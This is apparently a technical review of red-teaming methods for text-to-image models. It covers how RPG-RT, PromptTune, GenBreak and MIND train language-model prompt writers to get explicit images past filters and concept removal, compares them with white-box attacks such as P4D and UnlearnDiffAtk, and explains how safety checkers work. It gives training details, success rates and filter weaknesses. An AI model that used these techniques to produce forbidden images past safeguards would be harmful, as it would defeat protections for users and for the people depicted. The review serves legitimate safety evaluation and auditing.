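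Each training step raises the log-probability of w and lowers that of l with equal weight, β × (1 − σ(z)), where z is everything inside σ. The weight starts at half of β. It shrinks towards zero for pairs the writer already orders correctly and grows towards β for pairs it orders wrongly, so training concentrates on its mistakes. If two versions open with the same words, those words cancel out of the loss, and the writer learns only from the point where the versions diverge.

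The loss depends on a difference, so it can also fall when both versions become less likely, as long as l drops further. The lost probability then goes to prompts that nobody has tried. This is one reason to collect new responses after each round of training.

### Ten rounds of thirty rewrites

RPG-RT runs ten rounds. In each round, it collects responses to 30 new versions of every test prompt, trains the scoring model and forms the pairs. It then trains the prompt writer on the pairs in one pass, and the updated writer starts the next round. Early on, when successes are scarce, RPG-RT resends a successful version to collect more harmful images, but no more than three times, so that the data stay varied.

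The prompt writer is Vicuna-7B, an open language model without safety training. Cao and colleagues chose it because a safety-trained model might refuse to write the prompts. They train it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable correction to some of the model's matrices. Each correction is the product of two narrow matrices, 64 entries wide. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

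All test prompts share these corrections, so what the writer learns from one prompt affects how it rewrites the others.

### When the training pays for itself

Cao and colleagues compare the costs of several methods. Dividing each method's total cost by its cost per prompt gives 30 test prompts.

| Method | Queries for 30 prompts | Queries per new prompt | Time for 30 prompts | Time per new prompt |
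|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 1,500 | 50 | 1.1 hours | 2.1 minutes |
| FLIRT | 30,000 | 1,000 | 33.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| RPG-RT | 9,000 | 0 | 24.2 hours | 2.1 seconds |

Training RPG-RT takes 9,000 queries (30 prompts × 30 versions × 10 rounds), after which it rewrites new prompts without querying the service. SneakyPrompt uses 50 queries per prompt and FLIRT uses 1,000, so RPG-RT breaks even with them at 180 and 9 prompts, respectively. A tester with 20 prompts would use fewer queries with SneakyPrompt, while one with 1,000 prompts would save 41,000 queries by training RPG-RT instead.

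These figures overstate RPG-RT's efficiency. The main experiments on nudity used 95 test prompts, which would take 28,500 queries at the same settings. The break-even points would then be 570 prompts for SneakyPrompt and 29 for FLIRT. Because training takes a full day, the 30-prompt version breaks even on running time only after about 700 prompts for SneakyPrompt and about 22 for FLIRT.

The "zero queries" figure also covers only writing the prompt. The tester still has to send the prompt to find out whether it works, and the writer's first attempt often fails. If the tester allows 30 tries per prompt, as in the published evaluation, and SneakyPrompt's 50 queries include the successful one, the writer saves 20 queries per prompt and breaks even at 450 prompts.

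SneakyPrompt may not need 50 queries either. Jiang and colleagues found that it averaged between 2.07 and 17.9, depending on the defence and the prompts, which would put the break-even point between about 500 and 4,350 prompts. This range is only a rough guide because they tested different targets and, for filters, counted any prompt that got through as a success. None of these calculations accounts for RPG-RT's higher success rate, which would favour RPG-RT.

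### Prompts the writer has not seen

The savings depend on how well the trained writer handles new prompts. Cao and colleagues tested this on 94 I2P prompts with nudity scores between 30% and 50%. None were in the training set, which only had prompts scoring above 50%. RPG-RT received no further training, while the other methods ran their full search on the new prompts.

| System | RPG-RT, training prompts | RPG-RT, unseen prompts | Best other method, unseen prompts |
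|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in image filter | 43.16% | 37.94% | 15.57% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 97.26% | 96.77% | 57.27% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 76.95% | 69.50% | 69.15% |

The per-image success rate fell by at most 7.45 percentage points, so the prompt writer had learned more than how to rewrite 95 particular requests. Against Safe Latent Diffusion, however, RPG-RT beat Ring-A-Bell, which searches offline, by only 0.35 points, so its thousands of training queries gave it almost no advantage there.

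The test is also an easy one, because both sets of prompts come from the same collection and concern the same kind of content. RPG-RT failed with simpler test prompts in the rerun by Kharlapenko and colleagues, which suggests that a prompt writer that handles new prompts similar to its training prompts may still depend heavily on the choice of training prompts.

Small changes to the image model's settings had little effect on RPG-RT's success rate. On Stable Diffusion 3, changing how strongly the model follows the prompt left the rate at about 97%, and switching from square to wide or tall images lowered it to 89%. Cao and colleagues also adapted the method to Open-Sora, a video model. To save time, they trained on single frames and generated whole videos only for the final test. In that test, RPG-RT succeeded 67.33% of the time, and the runner-up, Ring-A-Bell, succeeded 35.33% of the time.

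### Systems the writer has not seen

Moving a trained prompt writer to a different defence is much harder. Cao and colleagues trained one writer on each of three systems and tested each writer on all three.

| Trained on | Tested on the built-in image filter | Tested on Stable Diffusion 2 | Tested on Safe Latent Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in image filter | 43.16% | 51.54% | 23.82% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.46% | 97.26% | 55.33% |
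| Safe Latent Diffusion | 4.00% | 76.53% | 76.95% |

The label "Stable Diffusion 2" may be a mistake, because its 97.26% is identical to the main result for Stable Diffusion 3, while the main result for version 2.1 is 97.85%. In either case, the model is safety-aligned and has no separate filter.

A writer trained on this model reached 55.33% against Safe Latent Diffusion, a concept removal method, but only 6.46% against the image filter. SneakyPrompt, run directly against the filter, reached 14.39%. Cao and colleagues explain that the filter often rejects strongly explicit images. A model without a filter never penalises the writer for producing images that are too explicit, so the writer can learn to produce images that a filter would block. Training on the filter transferred better, with 51.54% on the aligned model, perhaps because avoiding strongly explicit images lowers success less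 on an unfiltered model than producing them does on a filtered one.

So the writer learns some techniques that work on several systems and some that work only on its target. A low failure rate against someone else's trained writer is therefore weak evidence that a developer's system is safe, since a writer trained on that system might succeed several times as often. An outside tester's investment in training a writer can suddenly lose its value if the service adds a filter.

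It is less clear how much the training contributes in each case, because the results do not include an untrained Vicuna. The 55.33% could partly reflect what Vicuna could already do before training, and the 6.46% could be either an improvement on a lower rate or a decline from a higher one.

Making a familiar filter stricter can cause the same problem. Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two other prompt writers, one with FGPI's approach and one with Curiosity, an older reinforcement learning method, on the image model FLUX.2-klein-9B, protected by OpenAI's moderation classifier. With a threshold of 0.85, at which the classifier blocks only images it flags with fairly high confidence, 8.3% and 13.0% of attempts, respectively, produced explicit images. When the team changed only the threshold, lowering it to 0.05, both rates fell to zero. Training at 0.05 from the start did not help, because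 there were almost no successes to learn from. The test did not include RPG-RT, because it trains a new writer for each target, but RPG-RT also needs successes to learn from.

### Learning from winners alone

PromptTune (Jiang et al., Findings of EACL 2026) also trains a prompt writer on preferences, but collects them more simply. Mistral-7B-Instruct, without further training, writes two versions of each request. Each version's score is the CLIP similarity between its image and the original request, or zero if the service blocks it. PromptTune prefers the higher-scoring version if its score is above 0.26 and otherwise discards both.

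Under this rule, a harmless picture beats a refusal if it resembles the request closely enough, a ranking that RPG-RT avoids. PromptTune also collects all its pairs before training, so it cannot learn from what the improved writer does. It compensates with a training set of 66,000 requests. Two versions of each would take at least 132,000 queries, almost 15 times as many as RPG-RT's 9,000.

Jiang and colleagues used the pairs to train prompt writers in two ways. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate the winning versions and ignores the losing ones, while DPO uses both. The table shows how many of 100 prompts from each of three collections got past a text classifier after a single rewrite.

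| Prompt collection | Untrained writer | Supervised training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-56k | 24 | 13 | 71 |
| Civitai | 29 | 17 | 70 |
| ShortPrompt | 23 | 32 | 83 |

The prompt writer did worse than the untrained model on two of the three collections after supervised training. Training it with DPO on the same data made it do about 2.5 to 3.5 times as well as the untrained model. This is good evidence that failures are worth learning from, and it supports RPG-RT's decision to keep refused prompts as losing examples. A winning prompt may contain many features that had nothing to do with its success, and supervised training teaches the writer to copy them all. Comparing it with a losing prompt gives the writer some indication of which features mattered.

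The numbers measure only whether a prompt passed the filter, not whether its image was harmful. For two concept removal methods, which block nothing, Jiang and colleagues report the average CLIP similarity between image and request. DPO raised this average by 0.003 to 0.020 compared with the untrained writer. Against MACE, the tougher of the two methods, the trained writer's average was at most 0.011 above that of the original request, so most of what PromptTune learned was how to get past filters.

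A trained writer can also supply the starting prompts for another method. When SneakyPrompt began its search from PromptTune's rewrites instead of the original requests, its success rate against the text classifier rose from 46–88% to 96–98%. The average number of queries also fell, from 10.5 to 2.28 on the shortest prompts. A tester could combine RPG-RT with a search in the same way, using the trained writer for the first attempt and searching only if that fails.

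### Numerical rewards

*GenBreak*, presented at CVPR 2026, keeps the scores as numbers. It trains a language model first with supervised learning on curated examples, then with reinforcement learning that combines rewards for evading filters, producing harmful images, and writing coherent, varied prompts.

Numerical rewards preserve the size of the difference between versions, which is lost in DPO's preference pairs. Suppose three versions earn total rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Reinforcement learning typically compares each reward with an average, here 0.5, so it pushes the best version up strongly (+0.5) and the other two down more weakly (−0.3 and −0.2). For DPO, the same results become three pairs, and the pair with a gap of 0.1 is labelled the same way as the pair with a gap of 0.8.

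The drawback of combining rewards is that someone has to decide how much each one counts. If evasion and harm count equally, a harmless prompt that always gets through can earn as much as a harmful one that never does, which RPG-RT's rules prevent.

When a service refuses a prompt, there is no image to score. *GenBreak* avoids this problem by training the prompt writer on a surrogate, an image model that the tester controls, and then using the finished prompts against commercial services. The tester can examine every image the surrogate produces, including those that a filter would have stopped. However, a writer trained on one system can fail badly on another, as RPG-RT's transfer results show. A reward for evasion reduces this risk because the writer learns restraint even if the surrogate has no filter, but the writer still cannot learn about a defence that neither the surrogate nor its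 rewards represent.

### Estimating the defences

MIND leaves the prompt writer's weights unchanged and tries to identify what is blocking its prompts. Yang and colleagues, who published MIND in July 2026, divide responses into five types, compared with three in RPG-RT. The reward depends on P, the detector's probability that the image is harmful, and S, the CLIP similarity between the image and the request. The examples in the table use P = 0.8 for harmful images and require S to reach 0.26 for a match.

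| Response | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in words | 0 | 0 |
| Black or blurred image | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Harmless image | 0.5 × S | 0.125 when S = 0.25 |
| Harmful image that does not match the request | 0.5 + 0.5 × P, minus the shortfall in S | 0.84 when S = 0.20 |
| Harmful image that matches the request | 1 + P × S | 1.24 when S = 0.30 |

MIND's reward uses the extra detail oddly. A black image suggests that an output filter caught a forbidden picture, yet it earns less than a tenth of the reward that the harmless picture earns in the example.

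The five types are more useful for the defence profile, MIND's running estimate of the target. The profile records whether the system relies more on text filters or image filters, how strict it is, and how easily rewriting makes the picture drift from the request. It also keeps a blocking probability G for individual concepts. After a refusal in words or a harmless image, a language model names the concept that probably caused it and states its confidence, p. MIND then updates the estimate:

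G_new = G + 0.3 × (1 − G) × p

If G is 0.2 and p is 0.8, the new estimate is 0.39, and a second identical response raises it to 0.54. A black image instead shifts the profile towards image filters. Yang and colleagues call the formula an approximate Bayesian update, but a Bayesian estimate should also fall when there is evidence against it. No term in this formula can be negative, so it cannot lower a concept's estimate, even if MIND raised that estimate by mistake.

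A language model turns the profile into written advice, which the prompt writer uses to revise a group of five prompts over up to ten rounds. The prompt writer also receives strategies that worked earlier against similar profiles. Regardless of success rates, this approach is easier to interpret than RPG-RT because a person can read MIND's inferences about the system in the profile, whereas RPG-RT's are stored in its weights.

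Yang and colleagues tested the parts of MIND by weakening them one at a time, using SDXL and the 95 nudity prompts.

| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full MIND | 97.89% | 14.33 |
| Coarser feedback | 84.21% | 23.40 |
| No defence profile | 83.16% | 24.96 |
| No memory of earlier strategies | 91.58% | 15.40 |

When MIND received only yes-or-no signals for harm, similarity and refusal, it succeeded on 13 fewer of the 95 prompts and needed 63% more queries. Removing the profile worsened performance by almost exactly the same amount. The profile depends on the detailed feedback, so both tests probably measure the same effect, and the five types may help mainly because MIND has a profile to store them in.

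The benefit also depends on how a service refuses prompts. MIND can distinguish a text filter from an image filter when one returns words and the other a black picture. If the service sends the same refusal in both cases, MIND has only one kind of refusal, as RPG-RT does.

### Whether anyone has compared the signals directly

Yang and colleagues list RPG-RT among the methods that rely on coarse feedback, but they did not include it in their comparison of MIND with six other methods. The weakened version of MIND in their ablation reached 84.21%, but it had no scoring model, preference pairs or training, so that result is weak evidence of how RPG-RT would do.

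The published results look comparable because the two teams used similar tests and, in one version of MIND, the same Vicuna-7B writer. The table gives per-prompt success rates and includes MMA-Diffusion because both teams ran it.

| Defence | RPG-RT | MIND with Vicuna | MMA-Diffusion in RPG-RT's tests | MMA-Diffusion in MIND's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 98.95% | 80.00% | 14.74% | 42.11% |
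| Built-in image filter | 100% | 89.47% | 89.47% | 49.47% |
| ESD (concept removal) | 100% | 36.84% | 80.00% | 20.00% |
| SafeGen (concept removal) | 100% | 34.74% | 96.84% | 14.74% |
| SafetyDPO (safety alignment) | 100% | 61.05% | 89.36% | 38.95% |

RPG-RT is ahead in every row, often by a wide margin, which is evidence against the idea that three types of response are too few. But MMA-Diffusion's results differ almost as much between the two sets of tests, so differences between the tests could explain most of RPG-RT's lead against concept removal. RPG-RT also had thousands of training queries and 30 tries per prompt, while MIND uses a few dozen queries at most.

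The reruns by Kharlapenko and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Training with the team's stricter judge improved RPG-RT and two other methods, raising the share of explicit images from 0% to 13.0% for Curiosity and from 2.9% to 8.3% for FGPI's approach. The judge's accuracy therefore matters whether the method uses rewards, worked examples or preference pairs. The results can't be used to rank the methods, though, because the team tested RPG-RT on DALL·E 3 and the other two on the FLUX.2 model with a permissive filter.

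Kharlapenko and colleagues also used their own method, RISE, to test how to combine scores when successes are rare. RISE searches for general strategies and judges each one by the prompts it produces. On their local test system, 2.87% of prompts succeeded when a strategy's score was the average score of its five best prompts, and 0.92% when it was the average of all of them. Most attempts fail on a well-defended system, so averaging all the scores mainly rewards strategies that avoid refusals, a problem RPG-RT's rules don't have.

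No published study tests RPG-RT, PromptTune, GenBreak and MIND against each other. A fair test would keep the prompt writer, target, judge and number of queries the same and change only the signal. A simple start would be to train one Vicuna-7B on RPG-RT's pairs and another on pairs ordered by MIND's reward. This would also show whether ranking harmless images above refusals causes the damage that Cao and colleagues expect.

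## How black-box findings compare with white-box audits

Cao and colleagues also compared RPG-RT with P4D and MMA-Diffusion, two methods that use a model's internals. RPG-RT had a higher success rate than either of them on all 19 systems in the main test. A tester who has the weights can still send prompts and look at the pictures, and so could run RPG-RT too. The result therefore doesn't show that testers are better off without access. The difference must come from the particular methods or from how the researchers tested them.

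### How white-box methods use a model's internals

Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting4Debugging*, present P4D, which compares a safeguarded model with an unprotected version of the same model. At each step of drawing, a diffusion model predicts the noise to remove, and the prompt influences this prediction. P4D starts with a prompt, P, that makes the unprotected model draw a forbidden picture. It adds noise to that picture and shows the result, zₜ, to both models. The unprotected model receives P and predicts the noise ε. The safeguarded model receives a candidate prompt, P\*, and predicts ε′. The search changes P\* to reduce the squared difference between the two predictions at noise level t:

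L = |ε(zₜ, P, t) − ε′(zₜ, P\*, t)|²

Suppose each prediction had only two numbers. If the unprotected model predicts (0.5, −0.2) and the safeguarded model predicts (0.1, 0.1), the loss is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. A better candidate might change the safeguarded model's prediction to (0.4, −0.1), which lowers the loss to 0.02. Two models that remove the same noise at every step produce the same picture, so a close enough match should bring back the forbidden content.

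Gradients describe small continuous changes, but a prompt is made of separate words or word fragments (tokens). P4D therefore keeps a continuous version of the prompt, which it updates 3,000 times, and replaces each entry with the nearest real token whenever it calculates the loss. The P4D-N variant writes a new 16-token prompt, while P4D-K keeps the original prompt and inserts a new token after every third one.

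MMA-Diffusion, by Yang, Gao and colleagues (2023), searches for a prompt that contains no word from a list of sensitive terms but whose text-encoder embedding is close to that of the forbidden request. Starting from random tokens, it uses gradients through the encoder to estimate which replacements would raise the cosine similarity between the two embeddings. It tries a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best, and repeats. This search needs only the text encoder, so it is closer to grey-box than white-box testing. A separate part of MMA-Diffusion, for image editing, uses gradients through an image checker to alter an uploaded picture slightly so that the edited result gets past the checker.

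Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, developed UnlearnDiffAtk to test models after concept removal. Unlike P4D, it doesn't need an unprotected copy of the model. The tester supplies a picture of the removed concept and adds known noise, ε, to it. The search then looks for a prompt, c′, that helps the model predict this noise accurately:

minimise the average of |ε − ε′(xₜ, c′)|²

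Here xₜ is the noisy picture and ε′ is the prediction of the model under test. The method uses the diffusion model as a classifier, which works because the model predicts noise more accurately when the prompt describes the picture well. If the average errors for two equally likely descriptions are 0.2 and 0.5, the model gives the first a probability of e^(−0.2) / (e^(−0.2) + e^(−0.5)), or about 57%. UnlearnDiffAtk lowers the error to find words that the model still associates with the forbidden picture. It adds only three to five tokens to the front of the original prompt.

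UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against ESD on 76.05% of 142 nudity prompts, compared with 69.71% for P4D. It was also faster, taking about 26 minutes per prompt compared with 35. These rates include prompts that worked without any changes, which can account for a noticeable share of the successes. When Zhang and colleagues tested a version of ESD with churches removed, 14% of unmodified prompts still produced a church, and UnlearnDiffAtk raised this to 60%.

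### RPG-RT's comparison

The table shows per-image success rates for nudity against two concept removal methods, ESD and AdvUnlearn. The categories are the ones Cao and colleagues use.

| Method | Category | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box | 11.16% | 0.95% |
| P4D-K | White-box | 29.12% | 0.98% |
| P4D-N | White-box | 32.14% | 0.67% |
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | 8.46% | 0.74% |
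| Ring-A-Bell | Black-box | 31.05% | 0.25% |
| FLIRT | Black-box | 13.86% | 1.93% |
| RPG-RT | Black-box | 62.91% | 40.35% |

RPG-RT's rate is almost twice that of the best white-box method against ESD and about 40 times as high against AdvUnlearn. The older black-box methods did no better than the white-box ones against either defence, except for FLIRT, which had a small lead against AdvUnlearn.

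Cao and colleagues give no P4D results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, explaining that P4D's need to match an undefended model limits its use on newer versions. These models probably have no exact undefended counterpart, because their developers filtered the training data instead of adding a defence to a finished model. A black-box method has the advantage of not needing one. UnlearnDiffAtk doesn't need one either, but Cao and colleagues discuss it in their review of earlier work without including it in the comparison.

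### Why the white-box methods did worse

AdvUnlearn is an unusually hard target for P4D because its developers trained it against almost the same search. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, alternate between searching for a prompt that makes the safeguarded model's noise predictions match those of the original model, as P4D does, and retraining the safeguarded model to resist that prompt. P4D's failure against AdvUnlearn therefore shows that the training worked against the kind of search used in it, but is little evidence about white-box testing in general.

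AdvUnlearn also retrains the text encoder, which may explain why MMA-Diffusion failed. If MMA-Diffusion used the original encoder, it was matching meanings the target no longer uses. If it used the retrained one, the embedding of the forbidden request had probably lost the forbidden content, so matching it would achieve little. Ring-A-Bell relies on a public encoder and would have the same difficulty.

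The other systems give a different reason to doubt that access explains the results. On 17 of the 19, at least one of the three older black-box methods beat every white-box method. Ring-A-Bell was the best of the three on 11 of those 17. It searches offline, without using the target's internals or feedback, so its success is more likely due to its aim. Ring-A-Bell strengthens the forbidden concept in the prompt, whereas P4D and MMA-Diffusion try to recreate what the original prompt asked for. A test that counts exposed body parts favours strengthening the concept.

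RPG-RT had a further advantage because it trained over many rounds on the target's responses, using NudeNet, the same detector that scored the final test. P4D also generates pictures during its search, but it chooses its final prompt by how closely the picture resembles the original, so it never learns which pictures NudeNet would flag. ICER, which also learns from a detector's results, had some success against AdvUnlearn too. Learning from responses may therefore matter more than access to the weights.

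The tests ran MMA-Diffusion without its image component, which was reasonable because that component needs an uploaded picture and the tests began with text. The results against image filters therefore do not measure the method's full strength.

The missing UnlearnDiffAtk results matter most for ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk's published success rate against ESD is 76.05%, compared with 62.91% for RPG-RT, but the tests differed too much to show which would do better on equal terms. UnlearnDiffAtk kept each test prompt's random seed, while RPG-RT had to succeed with new seeds, and the teams used different prompts and counted successes differently. Such choices can change the results substantially. P4D's success rate against ESD was at most 32.14% in the RPG-RT comparison, 50.65% in its developers' own tests and 69.71% in the UnlearnDiffAtk tests.

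Gradients help less with prompts than with pictures, because a tester can adjust a pixel slightly along the gradient but has to replace a word with a different one. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that white-box searches are generally stronger, but acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive, particularly against language models. The two kinds of search also find different failures, since black-box methods often produce natural sentences and gradient methods often produce gibberish. Casper and colleagues suggest using the results of one as the starting point for the other. For example, a tester could start P4D from RPG-RT's prompts, or reward RPG-RT's prompt-writing model for matching an unprotected model's noise predictions.

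### What internals can show that prompts cannot

RPG-RT could not show what caused the failures it found, even if it found more than every white-box search. Someone with full access can test each layer of the system separately. Casper and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons to give auditors more than black-box access, because a developer who knows which part failed can repair it. Otherwise, developers usually train on the prompts that caused the failures, which may leave the underlying weakness in place.

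In the P4D experiments, Chin and colleagues switched off Safe Latent Diffusion's guidance while searching for prompts, then switched it back on to test them. This raised P4D-N's share of successful prompts against the strong setting from 34.03% to 50.25%. The guidance had made failures harder to find without preventing them. Someone testing only the protected model would have overestimated its safety, and a customer of a closed service can't switch the guidance off to check.

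Internals can also provide better evidence when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no harmful images. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would happen about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.1%. At the scale of OpenAI's service, that rate would still allow 4 million harmful images a week. The calculation also assumes that users write prompts like those in the sample, but people trying to get forbidden images do not.

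Casper and colleagues argue that a tester with internal access can look for evidence that a model lacks an ability. One approach is to train a small classifier on the model's activations. If the classifier can't detect a concept there, the model is less likely to act on that concept. Another is to search for harmful outputs by changing the activations directly. This is a harder test for the model to pass than changing the words of a prompt, because the search has more freedom. Neither approach proves the ability is missing, and Casper and colleagues describe the methods for reading concepts from activations as imperfect.

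AdvUnlearn shows how easily a tester can overrate a failed white-box attack. An auditor who ran only P4D and MMA-Diffusion would have seen success rates below 1% and might have concluded that the model was close to safe. RPG-RT got harmful images from the same model in 40.35% of tries, using prompts alone. A failed white-box search is reassuring only if the search was strong and differs from the one the developers trained against.

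### Erased or only hidden

A model that no longer draws a concept may have lost the ability to draw it, or may only have stopped responding to the usual words. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call the first destruction and the second avoidance in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They tested seven ways of removing ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the removed concept. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts that the model should still draw.

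| Removal method | Ordinary prompts | Learned token | UnlearnDiffAtk | Finishing a picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 26.8% | 62.1% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 21.0% | 54.8% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 16.6% | 36.9% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 7.2% | 45.4% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 10.3% | 6.1% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 3.7% | 21.2% | 52.8% |
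| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 3.2% | 52.2% |

The "learned token" test, called textual inversion, uses gradients to create an artificial word that makes the model draw the concept. In the "finishing a picture" test, the original model does the first 10 of 50 drawing steps and the altered model does the rest.

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts, but they differ clearly on the other tests. UCE recalculates the weights that connect words to the picture. Its model drew the removed concept for 71.2% of the learned tokens, so it could still draw the concept and had mostly learned to avoid it. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to become worse at drawing the concept, kept every rate below 7% but also made the model much worse at drawing other things. STEREO resisted both searches for inputs, but its model completed a fifth of the half-made pictures, so testing it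 with prompts alone would have been misleading.

Some of these tests give the altered model a lot of help. After the original model has run ten steps, the picture may already contain the outline of the concept. The altered model must still contribute something, or the results for gradient ascent and UCE would not differ so much, but the test doesn't measure how much. The learned tokens are limited in a different way, because they are lists of numbers that match no real word, so a customer could never type them into a service.

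Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, tested UCE and ESD by briefly retraining the altered models to see whether the erased concept would return. They conclude that current methods have critical limitations and call for changes to the model's deeper representations. Retraining is a realistic test for models with public weights, because anyone can do it. It is weaker evidence that the concept was still there, since the model may be learning it again from the examples. Retraining a model that had never seen the concept, and comparing the results, would help to distinguish relearning from recovery.

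Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, changed neither the prompts nor the weights. Their method, SAE-Audit, first gives the original and altered models pairs of prompts that differ only in the target, such as a cat or a dog in the same scene. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the original model's activations, breaks the activations of both models down into a few active features at a time. SAE-Audit then scores each feature:

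V = A × (1 − R)

A measures how strongly and consistently the feature responded to the concept in the original model. R is the fraction of this response that remains after removal, from 0 to 1. A feature with A = 2 scores 1.8 if only a tenth of its response remains, and 0.2 if nine-tenths remain. The method takes the ten highest-scoring features at each of three places in the network and combines their original responses into a fixed direction, d. It then adds this direction to the altered model's activations, h, while the model draws:

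h′ = h + α × d

The constant α sets the strength. As a control, the researchers added directions made from randomly chosen features.

Of the 67 testable combinations of concept and removal method, 40 counted as recovered because the chosen features clearly outperformed the random ones. Recovery succeeded for 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. All five nudity combinations were recovered, with success rates from 48% to 77%.

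The total of 40 is generous. The researchers tried two ways of choosing where to intervene, which recovered 22 and 37 combinations, and counted the better result for each combination on the same test scenes. When they repeated one successful test on fresh images, using a model from which UCE had removed cats, the success rate fell from 76% to 15% (7 of 48). The random control produced no cats, so there was still an effect, but it was below the researchers' threshold of 20 percentage points. Some apparent successes in the main test were also only fragments, such as cat fur without a cat.

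A more basic problem is that the added direction comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt does not mention it. The direction may therefore be supplying information the altered model has lost, instead of reviving information it still has. Shi and colleagues claim only that the altered model still responds to the direction, and leave open how much of the concept it retains. Failure to recover a concept is also hard to interpret, because the result can depend on which direction is added. A simpler direction, based on the average difference between activations, brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh and Monet where the selected features mostly failed.

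Black-box results are more useful here than the debate about access suggests. A rewritten prompt contains only words, with no partly generated image or borrowed activations. So when RPG-RT's prompts led the ESD model to generate nudity, the model must have kept the ability to do so, except where NudeNet mislabelled an image. Prompts can therefore show that a model retains a concept, but failing to elicit the concept doesn't prove that it has been removed.

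### Testing the model or the whole system

White-box tests often examine a model without the filters that a real service would add. Tests with P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk usually omit these filters, so their success rates can greatly overstate how often a user could succeed. In Cao and colleagues' tests, P4D-N succeeded 31.37% of the time against Safe Latent Diffusion alone, 13.56% with an image filter added, and 3.56% with both an image filter and a text classifier. The comparison is rough because the tests with filters appear to have used fewer prompts.

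Chin and colleagues found a similar gap when they tried prompts that had worked on all four of their open safeguarded models on closed services. The prompts succeeded 30.70% of the time on Midjourney but only 8.77% on DALL·E 3, which refused some requests and removed the nudity from most of the images it did return.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. It also notes that this avoids some of the risks of giving auditors more access. This is a good argument for including black-box tests, although their results hold only for the version and settings tested. It is consistent with Casper and colleagues' argument that such tests are insufficient on their own. The paper leaves open when an audit needs stronger access.

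People disagree mainly about whether the extra information from white-box access is worth the risk of leaking a company's weights and trade secrets. Casper and colleagues report that Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call this claim unsubstantiated. To limit the risk of leaks, they propose that auditors run white-box analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or work at the company's offices under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. How to design an interface that is both flexible and secure is still an unsolved problem.

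The importance of testing the bare model also depends on who can get the weights. On a closed service, a hidden concept can harm users only if a prompt elicits it and the image gets past the filters, so the whole system needs testing. People who download an open model can remove its filters, leaving only the bare model, and may find it easy to retrain the model to bring back a concept that was hidden rather than removed.

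## What safety filters catch and what red-teaming still finds

Customers of a closed service cannot remove its filters, so every black-box result measures the filters together with the image model. A filter can fail by letting harmful content through or by blocking a harmless request (over-blocking). Most filters score each prompt or picture and block any that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more harmless requests.

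### Filters that read the prompt

The simplest filter that Cao and colleagues tested blocks any prompt containing a term from a published word list. This filter takes little computation and is easy to inspect, but it ignores context, so it blocks harmless uses of a listed word and passes any harmful request that avoids the list. A text classifier learns from labelled examples and scores the whole prompt, so it can take context into account, but it may fail on text unlike its examples.

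Both filters check the words of the prompt, but the image model works from the prompt's embedding. A prompt that looks like nonsense can have nearly the same embedding as an explicit request. *GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) filters such prompts with a language model trained to turn embeddings back into words. The training uses a large set of unfiltered image captions and needs no adversarial prompts, because some of the captions are already explicit.

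GuardT2I then checks its reconstruction against a list of forbidden words and measures how closely the reconstruction matches the original prompt. An ordinary prompt and its reconstruction nearly agree, so a large mismatch suggests a hidden meaning. The filter runs while the image model generates the image and can stop it early. The operator can also read the reconstruction to see why GuardT2I blocked a request.

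### Filters that examine the picture

An image filter does not depend on how the user worded the request. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker is the best-documented early example. It computes the CLIP embedding of each finished picture and compares it with 17 stored concept vectors, each with its own threshold. It blacks out the picture if, for at least one concept k:

cos(picture, conceptₖ) > thresholdₖ

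Stable Diffusion's developers released the safety filter's concept vectors without the words they encode. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, encoded long lists of candidate words and looked for matches. They recovered 15 concepts exactly and the other two almost exactly. All 17 concerned nudity or sex. Three additional concepts, all depictions of children, make the 17 thresholds stricter, but none of the 20 concepts covers violence or gore.

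The developers said they hid the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues argue that the secrecy did more harm than good, because people building products on the model could not tell what the checker missed. The checker also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the prompt named Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz instead.

Three years later, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) still found these gaps when it ran a checker of this kind on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The checker blocked 16.5% of the pictures from harmful sexual prompts, 1.5% of those from violent prompts, and none of those from prompts that invaded an individual's privacy.

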